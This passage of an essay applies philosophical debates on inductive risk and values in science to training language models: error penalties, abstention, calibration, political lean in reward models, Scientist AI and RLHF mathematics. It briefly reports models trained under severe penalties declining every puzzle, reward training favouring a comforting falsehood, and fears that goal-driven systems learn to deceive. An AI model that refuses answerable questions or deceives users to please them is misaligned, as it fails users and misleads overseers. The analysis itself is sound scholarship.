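Magnus also describes people who make a judgement without weighing any trade-offs themselves. A hospital technician who prepares blood results by the standard procedure may know nothing about the trade-offs built into it. The values behind the result then belong to an institution, or to people who set the convention long ago. Magnus uses a borrowed term, "value inertia", for this. An engineer who reuses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward is in much the same position. So a person can train a model without judging which errors are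 worse, but only by inheriting a judgement that someone else made, perhaps for a completely different purpose.

### Models trained under different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether models learn to follow the threshold. They first tried just telling eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The questions were school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science problems. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99 per cent sure. The models typically said "I don't know" less than 1 per cent of the time and still got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong.

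The team then changed the training, using a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle had five to seven characters, and the team used 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing. A program checked the answers and gave the three-way reward described above. Each copy was trained with a different penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20), and the other settings were nearly identical.

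With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. Penalties made it more selective. Of the puzzles it answered, it got 84 per cent right with no penalty, 95 per cent with λ = 1, 97 per cent with λ = 2 and over 99 per cent with λ = 10. The paper also reports that wrong answers fell below 2 per cent of all puzzles for every penalty of 1 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent figure. Still, accuracy clearly rose with the penalty, and refusals depended on difficulty. With moderate penalties, the models declined 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones.

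With the most severe penalty, λ = 20, the model declined every puzzle, even though the threshold was only about 95 per cent and other copies could solve many of the easy puzzles more reliably than that. The copy with λ = 10 nearly did the same. Early in training it declined 97 per cent of the easy puzzles, then gradually started answering them again. A severe penalty can therefore teach a model to decline questions before it has learned which ones it can answer.

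The team rescored every copy under each penalty, and none was best under all of them. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when mistakes lost no points, but −2.36 when each mistake lost 20. The copy trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. The results were broadly as the table of 1,000 questions would suggest, though the copy trained with a given penalty did not always score best under it.

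The results on harder mathematics are more useful for judging how much depends on values. The team trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition problems. Without a penalty, it got 11.4 per cent of them wrong and nearly all the rest right. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25 per cent, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6 per cent. Almost anyone would accept that exchange, whatever their view of mathematical errors. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell further, to 2.75 per cent, but the model declined 34 per cent of the problems and got only about 63 per cent right. It lost about seven right answers for each additional mistake it avoided, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. Developers therefore do need to judge errors, but mainly once they have made the improvements that lose few right answers.

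Results were similar on medical exam questions, including a set the team had not used in training. But all of these questions have an answer key, and the models were small.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be best at every threshold if the instructions state it, which would let each user choose the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems by varying the penalty during training and including it in the prompt. The model declined more problems when the stated penalty was higher, but the rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. For now, the penalty the developer sets in training seems to matter much more than the one a user states.

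Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with instructions alone. In *I-CALM*, they told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one, and gain 0.4 for saying "I don't know". A model that follows these payoffs should answer only when it is more than 70 per cent confident. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered nearly everything, and 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56 per cent of the questions, and about 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. That is a large improvement, although a calibrated model with a 70 per cent threshold would have got at most 30 per cent of its answers wrong.

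The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect in this study. Mohamadi and colleagues had announced penalties but offered no reward for "I don't know", which may explain why their prompts failed. The two teams also used different models and kinds of question, so the reason is uncertain.

### Can science set its own thresholds?

Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the argument from inductive risk. They hold that scientists can set thresholds for evidence by balancing two of science's own aims, discovering real effects and avoiding false ones. The right balance depends on conditions such as a field's usual sample size and the share of its hypotheses that are likely to be true. Particle physicists demand far stronger evidence than psychologists because these conditions differ, and the difference need not reflect any view about how much mistakes harm society. Social scientists apply the same significance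 level whether a hypothesis pleases feminists or conservatives.

They admit that nobody can justify a precise cut-off, but they do not think this makes thresholds arbitrary. "Tall" is a meaningful word even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest. Douglas's approach would also put at risk a benefit of shared thresholds, since researchers would struggle to compare their findings or build on them if every hypothesis had its own standard of evidence. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), the latest version of the paper, connects the argument with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable procedure produced it. On this view, science should be judged by how well it controls errors over many studies, not by how certain a single claim is.

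This is a good defence of shared standards, and it applies to models too. Users would benefit from knowing that a model answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. But the defence does not explain why the figure should be 90. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model's reliability is fully known, and all three policies remain reasonable. Science may avoid this problem because other researchers can repeat a study and correct its mistakes, so a field can choose whichever error rate helps knowledge grow fastest. But a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain will not run a study to check the answer.

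Uygun Tunç and Tunç also rely on the philosopher Isaac Levi's 1960 distinction between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it. Social consequences may lead a government to restrict a chemical on weak evidence without affecting whether scientists accept that the chemical is dangerous. This may well be right about scientists. But a developer who sets a penalty is acting, because they are deciding how often a product will give wrong advice to people who are likely to follow it. So even on Levi's view, the developer should consider the consequences.

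Uygun Tunç and Tunç's strongest objection concerns the limits on how far values may move the threshold. Researchers could confirm almost anything if the threshold were lax enough, or deny almost anything if it were strict enough. A company could require 99.9 per cent confidence before its chatbot mentions that the company's product is harmful, and call this caution. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that critics of the value-free ideal face a dilemma. If the limits are epistemic, the critics have returned to the ideal, and if there are no limits, they have allowed wishful thinking.

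The dilemma leaves room for a middle position, in which epistemic limits can rule out extreme thresholds and values decide within the remaining range. Hoyningen-Huene argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that judgements about inductive risk do not threaten objectivity, because they do not lower the thresholds that science sets. A developer could similarly let concern for users raise a minimum penalty but never reduce it. This would not stop the company that demands 99.9 per cent, so the developer would also need a rule that equally serious mistakes carry equal penalties, regardless of whom the truth embarrasses.

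### Dressel's perfect scientist

Dressel asks whether Rudner's argument works for the perfect scientist Rudner had in mind. He imagines an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science before everything else. The agent assigns a value to each possible outcome of a decision, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The values include both scientific benefits and benefits to the rest of the world, and the agent decides how much weight to give each kind.

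This agent can give the rest of the world no weight. Dressel therefore concludes that value-free decisions are possible in principle, contrary to what Rudner claimed. He considers the objection that ignoring the consequences for other people is itself a moral judgement. He replies that the agent only assumes that scientists may ignore such consequences, which is already part of the value-free ideal.

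But Dressel also thinks the perfect scientist should sometimes use ethical values. If two options are equally good for science, it would be better for the scientist to choose the one that helps people than to roll a die, since science loses nothing. He expects such ties to be fairly common, because scanty evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4, and may give no clear scientific reason to prefer either option. When there is such a reason, the scientist should follow it.

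This result gives a developer less freedom than it might seem to. The perfect scientist can ignore outside consequences because the aims of science already determine how good a truth is and how bad an error is. Dressel grants that values may have helped set those aims. For a language model, λ is part of the aim, so the developer has to choose it before the model can maximise anything. Most people also don't use chatbots to advance science. They want to know whether to call an ambulance or how to fill in a tax form, and the main reason to answer them is the benefits that Dressel's agent may ignore.

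Dressel's argument about ties does apply to models. If a model's confidence in an answer is somewhere between 85 and 95 per cent and the threshold for answering is 90, accuracy gives no clear reason either to answer or to stay silent. In that case, it is better to decide out of concern for the user than by chance.

### Hedging

Gregor Betz, who made the democratic argument for the value-free ideal, argues that scientists can also avoid inductive risk by hedging. They can state their assumptions, give a range where a single figure would be doubtful, or say that the evidence does not settle the matter. A sufficiently cautious statement is almost certain to be true, so scientists don't have to consider what would happen if it were false.

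Models can do this as well. Kalai and colleagues mention a model that is unsure of someone's birthday and could say "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. But a developer who rewarded every true statement equally would get a very vague model. Vague answers therefore have to earn less, and somebody has to decide how much less. Suppose the model is 60 per cent sure of the exact date and 95 per cent sure of the season, and that a correct date earns one point and a correct season half a point. With no penalty for mistakes, the exact date has the higher average score, by 0.6 to 0.475. With a one-point penalty (λ = 1), the season wins by 0.425 to 0.2. A developer who wants a model to hedge sensibly therefore has to choose both λ and how much precision is worth.

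Dressel replies to Betz that hedging works only up to a point, because scientists often cannot remove the uncertainty without making their results useless. In the coughing example, "no research shows that coughing stops a heart attack" is safer to assert than "coughing does not stop a heart attack", but a frightened person may take the hedged version to mean that coughing is worth a try. A developer choosing between the two sentences has to consider how people will understand each one and what could happen to those people as a result.

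### Leaving the decision to the user

Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply to Rudner is probably the best known. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision about whether to act on it to the people who use it. A quiz player and a nurse could then receive the same answer with the same 80 per cent confidence. The player might use it and the nurse might look for a more certain one, and the scientist would not have had to judge how bad a mistake would be for either of them.

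A reward can encourage this behaviour. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for models that report a confidence s with each answer. It is based on imagined users with every possible threshold t between 0 and 1. A user accepts the answer if s is at least t, gains 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong. The model's score is the average over all the users, which is s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. A wrong answer scores about −0.5 at 70 per cent confidence and about −3.6 at 99 per cent.

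If the true probability of being right is p, the model's average score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Wu and colleagues give every threshold equal weight, but they allow for other weightings, such as one that emphasises cautious users. Honest reporting still scores best under any weighting that counts every threshold, because accepting an answer helps exactly those users whose threshold is below p. This is an important point in Jeffrey's favour, because people who disagree about how bad different mistakes are can still agree on what an ideal model should report.

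Real models fall short of this, so the weighting matters. If one model is overconfident at the top of the scale and another in the middle, which one scores better depends on which users are given the most weight. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that even the leading ones could be severely overconfident, though correcting the reported figures afterwards helped. These models are no longer the newest, so the size of the problem may have changed.

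Critics of Jeffrey make the more basic objection that reporting a hypothesis as 90 per cent probable means accepting another claim, that 90 per cent is the right figure, which could also be wrong. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that this regress soon ends in a well-run study, because statistics gives fairly precise limits for random error. Both sides are partly right about models. Suppose a developer checks 100 answers that a model gave with 90 per cent confidence and finds 84 are right. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it is large enough to be worrying. Whether to release the model anyway depends partly on what users will do with it. Checking 10,000 answers would nearly remove the doubt about average accuracy, but the model could still be overconfident about a rare heart condition that hardly appears in the test.

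Jeffrey's proposal also requires a user who can set a threshold. A hospital could have a program pass on a model's answers above 95 per cent confidence and send the others to a nurse. The hospital would then be responsible for the threshold, and it knows more about its patients than the developer does. This is realistic for short questions with checkable answers, if somebody has tested the model's calibration on similar questions. Long answers are harder, because they may contain dozens of claims with different probabilities, and readers will not want a figure after each one. A frightened person at home who is told that there is a 93 per cent chance that coughing is useless can't be expected to work out a threshold. The chatbot has to give that person plain advice, so the developer has to decide in advance how confident the model must be before giving it.

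## Would rewarding only truth keep social values out?

Suppose a developer has settled how heavily to penalise wrong answers and now wants to reward only truth, not kindness or politeness. This is about as close as training can come to the value-free ideal. Yet some philosophers think social values would still influence training, because facts alone never determine what a learner should conclude about new cases.

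### Why data are never enough

A learner sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and has to predict the next one. The rule 2n gives 8. The rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) fits the same three numbers, because the added part is zero for each of them, but it gives 14. Infinitely many other rules also fit, and infinitely many would still fit after a fourth number eliminated some. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The learner needs another standard to choose a rule, and most people would choose 2n because it is simpler.

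The same problem arises with a reward model. If a developer trains one on thousands of medical answers marked true or false, and the true answer is always the one a large health organisation would give, then "prefer what is true" and "prefer what official bodies say" both fit the data perfectly. The two rules give different results only where an official body is mistaken or has no view, and the data contain no such case. Which rule the reward model follows will depend on its structure, its training procedure and what it learned in pretraining.

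Computer scientists have proved formal versions of this point, known as no-free-lunch theorems. As Sterkenburg explains in *Values in Machine Learning*, for any method of learning from data there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. A method can therefore succeed only by making assumptions that suit the situation. Engineers call these assumptions the method's inductive bias, where "bias" does not imply unfairness.

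### Johnson's argument

Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that these extra assumptions bring in social values. Johnson sets aside prejudiced data and engineers under pressure to make a profit, since a defender of the value-free ideal can treat both as avoidable faults. Johnson then asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free algorithm.

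That engineer would still need what Johnson calls canons of inference, assumptions that narrow the possible conclusions to a manageable number. A defender of the ideal would recommend purely epistemic canons, such as those the philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson replies that nobody can cleanly separate these from social values, and develops two arguments from Helen Longino's work.

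One argument, about justification, starts from Longino's comparison of Kuhn's list with a rival list from feminist philosophy of science, which includes novelty and applicability to human needs. Novelty and consistency with accepted theories conflict. A researcher who thinks accepted theories have helped keep women out of view has a reason to want novelty, while one who is content with the present state of things has a reason to want consistency. In Johnson's reading, both choices rest on social views, so neither list is value-free. Phyllis Rooney had raised a similar doubt in 1992, and her targets included the fairly firm line that Longino's own earlier work had drawn between the two kinds of value.

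Johnson also argues that the social setting in which people apply an epistemic value can give that value a political slant. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping drug that American regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences between men's and women's metabolism, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on driving showed that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood in the morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson attributes the mistake to the epistemic value of simplicity. The researchers assumed as few kinds of patient as possible, and they assumed a male patient because their society treats men as the standard case.

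The example shows how a respected scientific standard can obscure a social habit, though simplicity itself may not have been at fault. Researchers could have tested the false assumption that men and women process the drug alike by measuring blood levels in both. Social attitudes probably help to explain why nobody thought the test important enough, but once somebody checked, ordinary evidence was enough to expose the error.

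Johnson also applies the argument to COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then showed that several reasonable definitions of fair accuracy generally can't all be met at once.

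In a made-up example, two groups of 100 people are given high or low scores for their risk of reoffending. In both groups, 60 per cent of people with high scores reoffend and 10 per cent of those with low scores do, so the scores are equally reliable. But 50 people reoffend in the first group and only 20 in the second. The first group must therefore have 80 people with high scores, including 32 of the 50 who never reoffend. The second must have 20, including 8 of the 80 who never reoffend. The rate of false alarms is 64 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. An engineer told only to "be accurate" would still have to choose between equally reliable scores and equal rates of false alarms.

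### The step in dispute

Nobody in this debate denies underdetermination, the claim that the data need supplementing. Johnson infers that the supplement brings in social values, but Sterkenburg thinks this inference needs more argument.

Sterkenburg's main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It learned from labelled images of 16 by 16 pixels, and countless rules would have fitted them. The engineers narrowed the choice by designing the network around what they knew about shapes. For instance, they assumed that if a detector for a small feature is useful in one part of an image, it will probably be useful in other parts too. This assumption goes beyond the data, but the engineers adopted it because they thought it was true of images, and it has nothing to do with how society should be arranged.

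Simplicity can have an epistemic justification too. Suppose a learner picks, from a fixed set of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training examples. Statistical learning theorists have proved that if the set is limited enough and there are enough examples, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, and even the best rule in the set may be poor. Still, the result gives someone who cares only about accuracy a reason to prefer a limited set. That reason is weaker for today's language models, because very large networks often do well on new cases even though they can represent an enormous set of rules, and theorists don't yet fully understand why.

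Johnson could answer that these justifications eventually rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which nobody has found a way to prove from scratch. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century. Sterkenburg accepts this, but social values can't supply the missing proof either.

Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are value-free. He holds that designing them unavoidably involves choices that evidence alone doesn't settle. LeCun's team, for example, had to replace the most natural measure of error because their training method needed a smoother function. Somebody also had to judge that their images, taken from post passing through Buffalo, New York, were representative enough, and the network later failed on some styles of handwriting that the sample lacked. Sterkenburg leaves open whether computational convenience belongs in the same category as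 ethics. He suggests treating the rival ideas of fairness in the COMPAS case as part of deciding what the system should aim at, which comes before the problem of generalising from data, but he admits that engineers can't keep the two stages fully apart in practice.

This seems the better account of the disputed step. Underdetermination allows social values to play a role without showing that they do, or which values those would be. But the account offers limited reassurance to a developer who wants to reward only truth. Someone still has to decide whether a half-true answer earns half a point and how many medical questions to include, and Sterkenburg argues only that some of the reasons for such decisions are epistemic.

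A standard of accuracy can have social consequences even if nobody accepts answers for social reasons. After a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers increasingly tested models in settings with huge amounts of data and computing power. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that this way of testing favours values such as the centralisation of power over others such as privacy and environmental sustainability. One model can beat another when data are scarce and lose when they are plentiful, so the choice of test affects which looks better. That is a good reason to ask who benefits from a standard of accuracy, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted a particular answer as true because it would centralise power.

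### No free lunch and robot scientists

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan tries to reach a conclusion like Johnson's from mathematics alone. Without assumptions about the problem, a learner cannot use predictive accuracy to decide which hypothesis to prefer. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't appeal to accuracy. Dotan doubts that this justification can be purely epistemic and proposes non-epistemic values as natural candidates to supply it.

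Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, reject the starting point, that the theorems make all hypotheses equally likely to be wrong. Four yes-or-no questions, for example, have 16 possible sets of answers. Once a learner knows the first three answers, two sets remain, one with "yes" for the fourth question and one with "no". If all 16 sets were equally likely to begin with, those two are equally likely as well, and the first three answers tell the learner nothing about the fourth. Treating the sets as equally likely therefore already assumes a world in which nothing can be learned from experience. Sterkenburg makes the same criticism, but adds that Dotan needs only the weaker point that every learner must assume something, which is where Johnson's argument began.

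Sikorski and Liu also argue that value-free justification is possible because robot scientists already do it. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot scientist as a system that couples AI with laboratory robotics to test hypotheses in real experiments. An early one, which Ross King and colleagues presented in 2004, could propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values play a part when such systems construct and test hypotheses.

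A robot without ambitions or politics is safe from some of the temptations that ruin human research. It could not accept a theory because it suited socialism, as Lysenko did, unless somebody built that error in. But the debate is about the robot's designers, who had to decide when a hypothesis had survived enough experiments. The argument from inductive risk applies to that decision as it does to a scientist's. The robot may therefore be a good example of keeping values out of the direct role, where they would count as evidence, but a weaker example of keeping them out altogether. It also differs from a reward model because it tests its ideas against nature, whereas a reward model learns from what people have written and marked as true.

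### Reward models trained only on facts

Whether a reward for truth stays politically neutral is partly an empirical question. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Previous research had found that pretrained models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after further training. That training usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so nobody could tell which caused the shift, and Fulay and colleagues tested truthfulness on its own.

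They built reward models on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each reward model on one of four sets of facts and falsehoods to score the true statement in a pair above the false one. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw false answers from models, FEVER has claims about people and things taken from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers school-style science. The team made the fourth set by having two language models write 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods.

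The team then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements that were not in their training data. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, both written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was instructed to match them in style and length. The team had trained models of three sizes on four sets of facts, training each of the 12 combinations five times on different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score, and the lean was usually greater in larger models. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

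Left-leaning statements may be true more often, at least in this collection. If so, a reward model that had learned to recognise truth would be correct to score them higher, and the lean would not be a defect. The breakdown by topic doesn't fit this explanation very well. Human influence on the climate is the obvious topic where the evidence favours what many Americans regard as the left-leaning side, yet the truth-trained models' lean on climate change was not reliably different from their overall lean. Their lean was by far the strongest on labour unions, where people disagree largely about what is fair. On taxation and the death penalty, the same models leaned right. A science quiz can't teach a model to verify a statement that the government *ought* to do something, but the statements about unions may have contained more factual claims than one would expect. A study that separated factual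 from moral statements could find out.

Another possible explanation is that the sets of facts contained political content. Fulay and colleagues searched for such content by keyword, read the flagged examples and checked samples with another model. They found it in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of each other set, including 35 science questions about climate change. Before training the models, they removed the political examples they had found, so this explanation is unlikely to account for much.

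Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to mark down the word and so appear politically biased. The team trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences and tested it on the same political pairs. When trained on the facts that language models had written, it showed a similar lean, so style may well explain those three of the twelve combinations. Its results for the other three datasets did not clearly match those of the reward models, but a large network can pick up patterns of style that a three-word model misses. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive test statements for the side it leaned towards, and asking it to match their length would not prevent that.

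The remaining explanation is pretraining. A model trained on much of the internet may have learned that careful factual writing and certain political views tend to occur together, so rewarding factual writing would also reinforce those views. This would fit the finding that bigger models lean further, since they learn more such associations. It would also be compatible with pretrained models that start out leaning right, because the effect would depend on which opinions a model associates with factual writing, not on which ones it would express unprompted.

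The experiment can't confirm this, partly because all twelve combinations used the same family of models. If Pythia's pretraining caused the lean, the twelve results amount to little more than one. Repeating the experiment with other model families and with political statements written by people would help, as would training a reward model to prefer the *false* statement in each pair. If that model leaned right, the political lean would be tied to whatever the model uses to tell true from false, but if it still leaned left, the lean would have little to do with truth.

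Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. They studied only reward models, so their results don't show how far a chatbot's answers would shift. Their political categories are also mostly American. The safest conclusion is that a developer who rewards only facts can't assume the reward will be neutral on anything else.

### What pretraining leaves behind

In a January 2026 study, Christian and colleagues found better evidence that reward models carry over leanings. They also tested what it takes to remove the difference between Llama's "freedom" and Gemma's "love".

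Besides the collection of 77,000 comparisons, they used sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 drawn from a separate collection. The number of comparisons mattered much more than which collection they came from. Training longer on the same data would probably not have helped, because in the run with 77,000 comparisons the rankings settled about a third of the way through.

More data does not always solve the problem. The team also examined reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was still striking. Those researchers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too. The team also compared 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The difference between "freedom" and "love" went in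 the same direction in all 21 pairings and mostly grew with model size. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who likewise found that differences between starting models narrow during training but don't disappear.

None of these experiments measured political lean or rewarded truth, so they support the pretraining explanation of Fulay's result only indirectly. But they weaken the idea that a reward model contains only what its annotators or fact-checkers put there.

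The mathematics of RLHF gives another reason to expect leanings to survive. Christian and colleagues state the formula for the model that reward training aims at:

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, dividing one equation by the other gives

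π_r(A)/π_r(B) = π_base(A)/π_base(B) · exp(β[r(A) − r(B)]).

Suppose the reward measures truth perfectly and answers A and B are both true. Their rewards are equal, so the last factor is 1. If the reference model was three times as likely to give A as B, the trained model will be too. For example, a model asked what trade unions do might answer that they raise their members' wages or that they raise employers' costs. Both answers can be true, and a reward for truth doesn't change how likely the model is to give one relative to the other.

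Even an ideal reward for truth would leave pretraining to determine which truths a model states. The model could say nothing false and still give a reader a lopsided view of unions by discussing only wages. A developer could add a reward for balance, but would then have to decide what counts as balanced, which a reward for truth doesn't settle.

Pretraining can thus affect the result through both the reference model and the model from which the developer builds the reward model. Letting the trained model move further from the reference model does not remove leanings in the reward model.

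### A system designed only to explain

Johnson allows that the value-free ideal might hold for one narrow step, from fixed evidence to probabilities, but expects a program confined to that step to be of very limited use. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build something close to such a program. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without having goals of its own. Their motive is safety, because they fear that systems trained to pursue goals or to please people may learn to deceive them.

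The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. If several theories explain the data, the answer should reflect all of them in proportion to their probability.

The design also treats a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the system has to infer why. If thousands of pages recommend coughing during a heart attack, one explanation is that coughing works and another is that people have been copying a rumour. Training a model to imitate text, or to win approval from people who believe the rumour, doesn't reward it in the same way for telling these explanations apart. In principle, the design would also stop political opinions from seeming more probable merely because careful writers tend to hold them.

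Underdetermination remains, however. To calculate how probable a theory is given the evidence, the system needs a prior, meaning a probability for each theory before it considers the evidence. Bengio and colleagues favour theories with short descriptions. Sterkenburg points out that no prior is neutral, because every choice involves assumptions that suit some worlds better than others. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. If Sterkenburg is right about the disputed step, the designers can have good epistemic reasons for their prior, and choosing it would not make the system partisan. They will also have to approximate the calculation, because no computer can consider every theory, and the approximation will depend partly on how much computing power they can afford.

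Other choices concern how people use the answers. One planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for another AI system. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a set limit. Somebody has to define harm, which makes the estimate a mixed claim in Dung's sense. Somebody also has to set the limit, and a hospital might reasonably want a different one from a games company. These are value judgements, but people would make them openly and outside the part of the system that estimates what is true. That is an advantage over a reward that combines kindness, accuracy and the annotator's politics in a single number.

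No one yet knows how well the separation would work. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no tests of a complete system. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the plan. A fair test would have to include questions where most of what has been written favours one answer and the evidence favours another, because a system that had only learned to sound impartial would do well on almost all other questions.

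## When does a rewarded value take the place of evidence?

If developers can't keep values out of training, they need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Brown calls this the value-management question and separates it from the question of whether science should be value-free. Heather Douglas's answer, the best known, depends less on which value someone holds than on the role it plays in their reasoning.

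### Direct and indirect roles

A value plays a direct role when someone treats it as a reason to accept or reject a claim, and an indirect role when it helps them decide how much evidence is enough. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas borrows an example from the philosopher John Heil. Drivers check their oil and water more carefully before a long journey than before a trip across town. The car is no more likely to have a fault, but a mistake would matter more, so the value has an indirect role. If a driver took their eagerness to leave as a sign that the engine was sound, that eagerness would have a direct role.

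*Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* (Lewens, 2025) explains that Douglas lets values directly settle what to study, whether to experiment on animals and whether to publish results that somebody could misuse. These are decisions about what to do, and values are the right kind of reason for them. Douglas rules out this direct role when scientists interpret evidence or decide whether to accept a theory. If a preference could support a claim at that point, Douglas asks, why would anyone need evidence for it, and what would stop people from rejecting evidence simply because they disliked it?

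New evidence helps distinguish the two roles. A value in the indirect role matters less as evidence accumulates, because very strong evidence meets both strict and lax standards. Douglas therefore suspects bias in experts whose views don't shift when new evidence arrives, or who cannot say what evidence would convince them.

### How annotators' choices become a score

Douglas writes about people who have reasons, but a reward is only a number. Developers usually get that number from annotators' comparisons by means of the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical method for ranking things by how often each one beats the others. The rule gives each answer a score r and takes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B to be

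P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

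Suppose 73 per cent of annotators prefer the comforting false answer about coughing to the blunt accurate one. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the false answer one point higher. Neither the score nor the comparisons behind it record why the annotators preferred that answer.

### What a one-point lead does

The next step is to train the language model on these scores. The training procedure looks for the highest value of

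average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero if they haven't moved. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible model is the one in the formula given earlier, which they write as

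π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the reference model. Here β divides the reward instead of multiplying it, so a small β does what a large β did in the earlier version.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π\* is the model that maximises the training objective. For any model π, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical.

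Suppose the reference model gives the accurate answer about coughing with probability 0.8 and the comforting false one with probability 0.2. The odds of the false answer are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Its one-point lead in reward multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the odds become 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, a probability of 0.40. With β = 0.5, they become 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85, a probability of 0.65, so the model now gives the false answer more often than the true one.

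The penalty keeps the model from switching completely to the false answer. Suppose the accurate answer scores 0, the false one scores 1, and β = 1. A model that always gave the false answer would earn 1 point but incur a penalty of 1.61. A model that gave it 40 per cent of the time would earn an average of 0.40 points and incur a penalty of only about 0.11.

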